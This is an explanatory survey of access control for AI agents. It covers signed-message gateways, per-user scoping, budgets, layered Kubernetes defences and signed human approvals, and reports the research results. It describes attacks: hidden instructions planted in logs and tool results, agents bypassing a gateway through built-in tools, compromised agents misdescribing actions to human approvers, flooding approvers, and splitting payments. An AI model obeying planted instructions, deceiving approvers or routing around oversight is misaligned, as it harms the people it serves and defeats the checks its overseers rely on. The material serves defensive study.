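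The module's query slowed sharply for users with more hotels, from 1.1 seconds for ten hotels to 10 seconds for 15, because the database switched to a slower search method. Views, the safer design, were also faster, taking 0.9 seconds for ten hotels and 1.5 seconds for 20. The number of hotels at which the module's slowdown occurs depends on this particular database. But the slowest requests came from the users with the most access, and a company under pressure to speed up its system would be tempted to loosen the checks on them.

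How a view tests the scope matters even more. When the view passed each row's hotel number to a function that searched the user's list, the database had to scan the whole index, and the query took 5.8 seconds. When the researchers turned the list into a small temporary table and joined it to the bookings, the database looked up each hotel directly and finished in 0.1 seconds. The join works this way only where the tenant column has an index, and about a fifth of the tables lacked one.

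### A gateway that verifies each message

The hotel design protects one database. A company whose agents use many tools may prefer a gateway, a separate service that allows or denies each tool call. Kodathala's aiAuthZ, released in July 2026, is a gateway that ties every call to a recent message from a verified person.

Each user has a secret key, and the user's software signs every message with the same HMAC function that macaroons use:

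signature = HMAC(*K*ᵤ, user, session, hash of the message, nonce, time)

*K*ᵤ is the user's key. The nonce is a random value that the gateway accepts only once. The gateway then works as follows:

1. It refuses a message if its time is more than 300 seconds off, its signature is wrong or its nonce has appeared before.
2. It ties the session to the user who sent the first verified message and refuses messages from anyone else in that session.
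3. It requires each tool call to carry the identifier of the latest verified message, and takes the user from that message.
4. It checks whether the user's role may use the tool, then whether the arguments are acceptable, then whether the user has exceeded a rate limit.
5. It records the decision and returns it before the tool runs.

If Dana signs a message in which she claims to be payroll-admin, the gateway ties the session to Dana and applies her own role. If she captures one of the administrator's signed messages and resends it, the gateway rejects it because the nonce has already been used. She would need the administrator's key to sign a new message as the administrator.

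The gateway stores the policy on its own machine, and the agent has no credentials to read or change it. The gateway refuses any tool that the policy doesn't list, following Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to deny access by default. The policy's rules for tool arguments cover file paths, web addresses, recipients and the size of written data, so the payroll company would have to add a rule for team numbers or leave that check to the payroll server.

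Each refusal comes with a reason, such as a role that isn't on the list. Dana can learn the policy from these replies, so she will find any gap in it sooner. Saltzer and Schroeder would accept her learning the policy, since they hold that a protection mechanism shouldn't depend on attackers' ignorance of its design.

Each log entry includes a hash of the one before, so changing an old entry invalidates every later hash. Someone who controls the database could still recompute the hashes, and the company would notice only if it had stored a recent one elsewhere. The gateway also holds every user's key and could sign messages as any of them. The company can therefore use the log as evidence that Dana sent a request, but an outsider who distrusts the company can't rely on it.

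### Fifteen models behind the gateway

Kodathala's refusal rates of 38% to 100% come from eight attack scenarios, each run five times per model. He counted an attack as attempted if the model made the dangerous call at least once in the five runs. The range excludes one of the 15 models, Qwen3 Max, which completed four scenarios and refused one of them. Together, the 15 models attempted the dangerous call in 44 of 116 model-scenario combinations. The gateway blocked all 44, so the residual attack success rate was 0% for every model.

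That zero follows almost directly from the set-up, as Kodathala acknowledges. Every scenario needed a tool reserved for the owner, the test treated the caller as a non-owner, and the policy denied such tools to non-owners. The result shows that differences between models no longer mattered once the gateway made the decision, but the test didn't measure how often a company would write the right policy.

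In a comparison on nine case studies reconstructed from *Agents of Chaos*, the full gateway blocked all nine. A version that checked arguments but not the sender blocked four. In the five cases it missed, the attacker impersonated someone and used a tool that the owner legitimately needed. Because the policy did not distinguish between senders, it could only allow the tool to everyone or deny it to everyone. A version based only on delegation tokens blocked none, though such tokens are meant to work alongside a policy. Kodathala wrote the two reduced versions himself, so their results are weak evidence about the products that inspired them.

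He reports that the gateway added at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision. That figure seems too low to include the two encrypted database writes he describes as part of each decision, and it leaves out the network trip to a separate machine. The true delay is probably still small compared with a model call of one second or more.

Kodathala, the sole author, tested his own system with policies he wrote. He has released the code and the records of the model runs, so others can check the work.

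### The banking test

He also used the banking tasks in AgentDojo, the set of hidden-instruction attacks on which Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent. The gateway's main rule was a list of approved payees. He compared the gateway with spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. Each condition had 20 combinations of user task and attack.

| Model | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
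|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | None | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | Spotlighting | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | Gateway | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Spotlighting | 10% | 100% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gateway | 0% | 80% | 40% |

No attack succeeded against either undefended model, so the gateway couldn't reduce the number of successful attacks. The models still made seven calls that served the attacker, including payments and two password changes, and the gateway blocked them all. Two attacks succeeded under spotlighting, which is too few to show that spotlighting made the models more vulnerable.

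The gateway also blocked a legitimate payment because the user had never paid that person before. This one refusal lowered the completion rate for tasks without an attack from 100% to 80%, which suggests that there were only about five such tasks, too few to show how often this would happen. But any list of approved payees will block new suppliers as well as thieves, so somebody has to approve each new payee by a route the agent doesn't control.

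Signed messages did not help here, because the hidden instructions ran under the active user's own identity. Kodathala points out that any system with the same list of payees would have blocked the same calls.

### Tools that never reached the gateway

In tests with two agent programs, Kodathala left their built-in tools for running commands, handling files and using the web switched on alongside the gateway. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action without going through the gateway. This second route to the resource violated complete mediation, even though no check had failed.

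He offers three remedies. A configuration checker warns the company if an agent still has built-in tools that overlap with the gateway's. A locked network lets the agent's machine connect only to the gateway. The strongest, a credential broker, keeps passwords and keys on the gateway, which adds them to a call only after allowing the call.

The configuration checker helps an honest company find its own mistakes, but Dana can switch the tools back on if she controls the agent's machine. She can also send requests from another computer outside the locked network. If the company uses the broker, she can still run any tool on either machine, but neither machine holds the payroll server's credential.

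## What a compromised client can still do

How much Dana gains from controlling the client depends on whose permissions the payroll server applies to her requests. The table shows how many salary records she could reach under each of four designs. The company and its numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| What the server enforces | Records she can read | Records she can change |
|---|---|---|
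| The role she claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The permissions of the agent's service account, limited to reading | 1,000 | 0 |
| Her own entitlement | 30 | 0 |
| A credential limited to today's task | 10 | 0 |

The first row assumes that the server gives each request the permissions of whatever role it names, and that "payroll-admin" covers the whole company. In the second row, the server authenticates the agent but never looks up Dana. For the zero in that row to hold, an administrator still has to remove the company service account's permission to change salaries. Until then, the second design is as bad as the first.

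The figure of 30 comes from applying the formula for reachable data to Dana's three teams. It assumes that the server takes her identity from a verified token, that the company's records list her teams correctly, and that she has no way around the check, such as the built-in tools that bypassed Kodathala's gateway.

The last row also holds only if the company's server narrows the credential and Dana's client never holds a wider one. Even then, the limit of ten records applies to each task separately, so if Dana can open a review of each team in turn, she will have read all 30 records by the end of the third. A task limit is therefore more useful for the real administrator, whose entitlement is much larger.

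### Permitted actions with harmful arguments

Counting records leaves out the harm Dana can do with permissions she really has. Suppose the company now lets managers award bonuses of up to $500 to their own staff through the agent. Dana could give $500 to a friend on her team who did nothing to earn it. The server would approve the bonus because she is allowed to award bonuses, the friend works for her and the amount is within the limit.

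The company can add rules about arguments, such as one bonus per employee each quarter, but that would also stop an honest manager from rewarding someone twice in a good quarter. Such rules also can't establish whether the friend deserved the money. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, concedes more generally that a policy can forbid arguments known to be bad but can't establish whether a permitted action is wise.

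A rule can also restrict where an argument comes from. *ToolFence* (2026) describes an agent that has to read a file and then make a payment. A message from another source gives it the attacker's account number, and the agent calls the expected payment tool with that number. *ToolFence* ties the argument to its proper source and checks the value before the call. This protects an honest user, but Dana could put the false account number in the proper source herself.

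Refusing an agent every tool missing from its initial plan can also leave a task unfinished, because the agent may discover halfway through that it needs one. The proposed remedy is to request permission for the missing tool and then check its arguments each time the agent uses it.

### Permitted calls that add up

Dana could also award twenty bonuses of $500, for a total of $10,000. To prevent this, the server has to keep a running total for each manager and refuse any call that would push the total over a set limit.

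*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a calendar-sharing task in which the user had consented to a limited total amount of disclosure and each of the agent's actions was permissible by itself. An agent running on Qwen3-30B exceeded the overall limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the user's stated purpose left 20 violations, a difference that could easily be chance. A guard that tracked cumulative disclosure left none, and it blocked none of 120 harmless runs.

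That zero was predictable, because the guard enforced the same limit that defined a violation. The comparison still shows that checking each separate action more strictly didn't help. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard.

In the payroll system, a cap on total bonuses would block managers who award them all in December. A longer accounting period would help those managers but would also let Dana spend the whole allowance in one afternoon.

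### When neither run breaks a rule

Some violations don't appear in any total. Pandey and colleagues describe an assistant that may tell outsiders when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In one run, the user has an ordinary meeting in a busy slot, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the user has a confidential interview in that same busy slot, and the assistant offers slot 11. Both offered slots are free in both runs, so each offer is acceptable on its own, but the difference between them shows that the hidden reason affected the answer.

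The rule they break concerns pairs of runs. For any runs *a* and *b* with the same purpose,

if Allowed(*a*) = Allowed(*b*), then Disclosed(*a*) = Disclosed(*b*)

Allowed is the information that the purpose permits the agent to use, and Disclosed is what it tells others. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that looks at one run at a time, and never raises a false alarm, can't detect a violation:

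1. A single run always agrees with itself, so it can't break the rule alone.
2. A monitor without false alarms never flags a run that is compliant by itself.
3. The monitor therefore never flags any run for breaking this rule.

They then asked nine language models to judge the individual actions in such pairs. Eight blocked nothing in 30 trials each, and the ninth blocked an action in three trials, compared with one trial of a harmless control. When the same models saw both runs together, eight detected the problem every time and Llama 4 Maverick detected it in 17 of 30 trials.

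The proof doesn't show how often agents cause the problem. In 80 runs of a scheduling test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no such leak. An early analysis reported one because the software treated answers as different when they offered the same slots in different words. Real agents' answers also vary at random, so comparing runs gives only statistical evidence that a hidden fact influenced them.

Preventing the leak is easier than detecting it. If the assistant receives only a list of free times, the reasons can't affect its answer. Pandey and colleagues note that this may require an extra run and loses whatever the hidden information would have contributed. Enforcing Dana's entitlement has the same effect on the payroll agent. If she asks for suggested pay rises, an agent that can read all 1,000 salaries might base them on team 9's pay. Giving it only her 30 records prevents this, but the suggestions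 may then fit the rest of the company less well.

### Data the user may read

Once Dana has her teams' salaries on her computer, she can send them to anyone or photograph the screen. The server can only limit what it gives her, for example by returning salary bands instead of exact amounts when bands are enough for the review.

Information-flow rules, which restrict where data may go after an agent has read it, are more useful when the agent works for an honest user. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes an attack in which an agent reads data legitimately and then discloses it without permission through the arguments of a tool call. Its defence checks the purpose, destination and field before the tool runs. With such a check, a payroll company could let the agent pass a salary to the payroll tool but not include it in an email to an outsider.

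That rule would also stop an honest administrator from confirming an employee's salary to a mortgage lender at the employee's request, unless the company added an exception.

Pandey and colleagues explain that software can track labelled data as the agent copies it, though with some false alarms. If the software also tries to track every way restricted data could influence a decision, it has to reject nearly every disclosure the agent makes after reading that data.

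### Exhausting what others need

Dana can also harm colleagues without seeing any of their data. She can send so many requests that the agent slows down for everyone, or use up the company's budget for model tokens, the units of text that providers charge for.

In a related attack, an outsider uses tool results to make the agent read far too much text or repeat a failing step. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) defends against this with budgets that the agent can't change. The company's software divides a task into fixed subtasks and gives each one a single budget. A gateway counts the tokens and stops a subtask that has used up its budget. A small shared reserve allows a limited number of attempts to resume interrupted work.

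The defence was tested on service tasks, such as airline and retail requests, with the model Qwen3.8-Flash. The baseline agent followed the same subtasks but had no budgets.

| Strongest attack of each kind | Change in tokens used | Success without budgets | Success with budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversized tool output | −76.9% | Not stated | 3 points lower |
| Text that stays in the context | −22.5% | 57% | 43% |
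| Repeated false errors | −5.1% | 43% | 48% |

Without an attack, both agents completed 76% of tasks. The budgets helped most against oversized output, where the undefended agent used about 913,000 tokens per task. Against persistent text, they saved far fewer tokens and reduced the number of tasks completed. When Chen and colleagues removed the reserve, task completion across all strengths of the persistent-text attack fell from 58% to 21%, so a hard limit with no way to resume would have stopped much legitimate work.

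A budget for each task doesn't stop Dana from submitting a thousand tasks, so the company also needs a limit for each authenticated user. If it applies the limit to the agent's service account instead, Dana can use up everyone's allowance. Giving each user a separate share prevents that, but it wastes capacity when some users are idle and slows a manager who needs to review three teams before a deadline.

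### A Kubernetes design that grants the attacker the agent

Podala Narasimha, an independent researcher, combines many of these controls in one design for agents that manage Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of machines that run a company's programs. These agents read logs, restart failing services and sometimes write and run their own code. The threat model assumes that a successful attacker controls every tool call and argument the agent produces afterwards. It also includes a user like Dana, who is allowed to make requests of the agent but tries to exceed her own authority.

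The design has seven layers:

| Layer | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Identity | A separate identity for each agent, combined with the user's when it acts for someone |
| Authorization and admission | Rules in the cluster itself that refuse forbidden changes |
| Execution isolation | A sandbox for code the agent writes, with an extra barrier between that code and the machine's operating system |
| Network | No outgoing connections except to listed addresses |
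| Tool mediation | A gateway that checks every tool call and its arguments |
| Data and secrets | Tool servers that keep passwords and keys out of the model's context |
| Runtime detection | Monitoring, and a rehearsed way to disable the agent |

Governance rules apply across all seven. They set budgets, stop repeated failed repairs and determine which actions need a person's approval. In production, for example, the agent may read freely and propose changes, but it needs approval to make a change directly and may not delete anything.

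In one worked example, an attacker writes a false instruction in a log, telling any agent that reads it to reduce a shop's checkout service to zero running copies. An agent that only reads logs passes a second agent a summary marked as quoted data. If the second agent still tries to obey the instruction, the gateway rejects the argument "zero". If the gateway is misconfigured, the cluster's own rule is supposed to block the change.

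As printed, the sample rule wouldn't do this, because it applies only to accounts in the agents' own section of the cluster. In the full design, a tool server in another section makes the change, and the rule doesn't match its account. Podala Narasimha says elsewhere that the rules should match tool servers too, so the flaw is only in the sample. But a company that copied the sample would have one fewer barrier than it thought. He lists inconsistent policies across layers as a remaining risk.

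Podala Narasimha reports no measured results, such as attack success rates, delays or costs, and the paper's table of which layer stops which threat is his own assessment. He proposes experiments that would switch layers on and off and measure the effect on both attacks and useful work. Until someone runs them, only reasoning supports the design, and that reasoning is strongest where two layers check the same action independently.

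He acknowledges that the layers have drawbacks. Closing the network breaks tools that fetch documentation, approvals delay repairs during an outage, and the agent that sees only summaries misses detail. The design must also leave one outgoing connection open to the model's provider, so any sensitive data in the context leaves the company through it.

### Human approval as a last check

When rules can't determine whether an action is wise, the company can ask a person to approve it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) argues that approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval itself and the approval covers exactly what the system then does.

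*Agents of Chaos* describes an example of the first condition. An agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, and both times the non-owner who had requested the reset answered.

Kodathala and colleagues illustrate the second condition with a hypothetical user who asks an agent to email a report to the boss. The compromised agent adds a hidden copy to an attacker's address, and the description it gives the user for approval omits the copy. The user would therefore approve a different email from the one the system sends.

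Their design, called ASU, works as follows:

1. The agent sends a tool call to a gateway on another machine. The gateway writes the call in a standard form, with every argument and recipient, and computes its hash *h*.
2. If the policy requires approval, the gateway shows a card on the approver's phone. Ordinary code writes the card from the standard form. The agent's own explanation appears only in a box marked as untrusted.
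3. The phone signs the approval with a passkey, a private key that the agent can't reach. The signature covers *h*, an identifier for this approval, a random value, and the terms of any permission for similar actions later.
4. The gateway verifies the signature and marks the approval as used.
5. It runs the call it stored in the first step. If the agent has since sent different arguments, the gateway refuses them.

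The design assumes an honest approver, so the card can't go to Dana's own phone. For a bonus above $500, the payroll company has to send it to someone with the right to approve the bonus, such as the payroll administrator.

### What the approval tests found

Kodathala and colleagues ran 27,108 scripted trials with simulated approvers. When an approval didn't name the exact action, attackers always succeeded in changing the arguments afterwards, reusing an old approval, or extending a permission to a new recipient. None of these attacks succeeded against ASU. A gateway that runs only the stored call should block them, so the trials mainly confirm that the software works as intended.

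The card's contents affected how often a simulated approver allowed attacks when the agent lied. In 609 attacks adapted from AgentDojo, the approver allowed 54% when the agent described them falsely. ASU's card reduced this to 3% for an approver who compared the card with the task, but the rate stayed at 54% for one who believed the agent's explanation. Removing the explanation from the card lowered the second approver's rate to 5%.

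Some companies already use language models as automatic approvers. Fifteen models tested in this role refused 30% of attacks when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the card. All 15 approved the email with the hidden copy when they read the description and refused it when they read the card.

The models also refused 16% of harmless requests when the requests were shown on the card, but none when they were shown as a description. Most of these refusals occurred because the test emails contained placeholder text, which the card revealed and the models treated as suspicious. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

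In the tests, the separate phone added no measurable protection over a trusted card on the agent's own machine, because no attack took over that machine's display. If Dana controls the machine, its display can no longer be trusted and the phone becomes necessary. The phone's signature also lets an outsider check later which action the approver's device signed.

Flooding an approver with requests still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated person who sometimes missed details, even with ASU's limits on the number of requests. Splitting a large payment into small ones that needed no approval always worked when the gateway didn't limit the total, and never worked when it did. The company would therefore need to add up Dana's $500 bonuses before deciding whether to ask the administrator.

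No people took part in these tests, and the researchers chose the error rates of the simulated approvers. The results are therefore little evidence of how often a tired administrator would notice a wrong name on a card. The researchers also tested their own design, although they have released the code and data.

These doubts apply less to their audit of ten existing agent frameworks, because other people wrote that software. In four of the eight cases where they could measure it, someone could change the agent's action after a person had approved it. None of the seven frameworks they tested for flooding limited the number of requests in one run.

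### Permissions granted by mistake

If an administrator assigns Dana to team 9 by mistake, the server will show her that team's salaries too. Baig and colleagues call this "a correct system serving a wrong policy".

The hotel server checks that each grant has the proper form, but it can't check whether the grant is correct. When it finds a malformed grant, it refuses the whole token so that the mistake is noticeable. This once locked a real account out of hotels it was entitled to. The user had been put at the wrong level of the group list, which an administrator could do with a single click. The server now records that mistake and ignores it.

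Unlike the locked-out user, Dana has no reason to complain, so the company has to find her extra team by comparing its permissions with an independent record, such as the personnel department's list of managers. It has to do this regularly, because a list that was right in January may be wrong after a reorganisation.

### A compromised gateway or signing key

Every design in this section relies on a trusted component to make or enforce decisions. Podala Narasimha trusts the gateway and the login service, and Chen and colleagues assume that nobody has taken over the gateway that counts tokens. If Dana obtained the login service's signing key, she could issue herself a valid token as the payroll administrator. The token would pass every signature check, and she could read and change all 1,000 salaries, as in the first design.

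A second check at the database helps if only the gateway has failed, but not against a stolen signing key if the database trusts tokens signed with that key. The company can keep the key in a separate signing device and replace it after a suspected theft. Replacing it invalidates honest users' tokens too, so everyone has to log in again.

Signed approvals offer some protection. A compromised ASU gateway could pay a bonus without approval, but it couldn't forge the administrator's signature, so an auditor who compared payments with approvals would notice the missing approval. If the attacker also controlled the page on the administrator's phone, however, the attacker could show one bonus and obtain a signature for another. Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge this attack, which works because a passkey signs a request without displaying it.

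### Logs that name the wrong person

If Dana steals the administrator's credential, the server will record Dana's actions in the payroll log under the administrator's name. The same thing happened in the hotel experiment, where actions in a borrowed session were logged under the session owner's name. Protecting the log against later changes doesn't help, because the entry was wrong when the server wrote it.

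A log can also fail to identify anyone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists three causes: several people share the agent's account, an agent that serves many people doesn't record which one requested each task, or the company never linked the agent to a responsible person. Its remedies include a permanent identity for each agent and a named owner. The payroll agent's log also needs Dana's verified identity for each task, because the owner's name shows only who is responsible for running the agent.

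Even a log with the right names may not show which data an agent read. Baig and colleagues admit that theirs records which tables a query used but not which filter it applied. If an agent reads data for the wrong hotel, and the user is entitled to see that hotel, the entry looks the same as one for the right hotel. The payroll server should therefore record the team as well as the user. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether Dana's agent stayed within the team under review.

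When a suspicious salary change appears under the administrator's name, the log shows only which credential the server accepted. Investigators must work out who used it from evidence such as the device, its location and what the administrator was doing at the time. They should also ask the administrator about the change in person or by telephone, since someone who stole the credential may be reading the administrator's messages.
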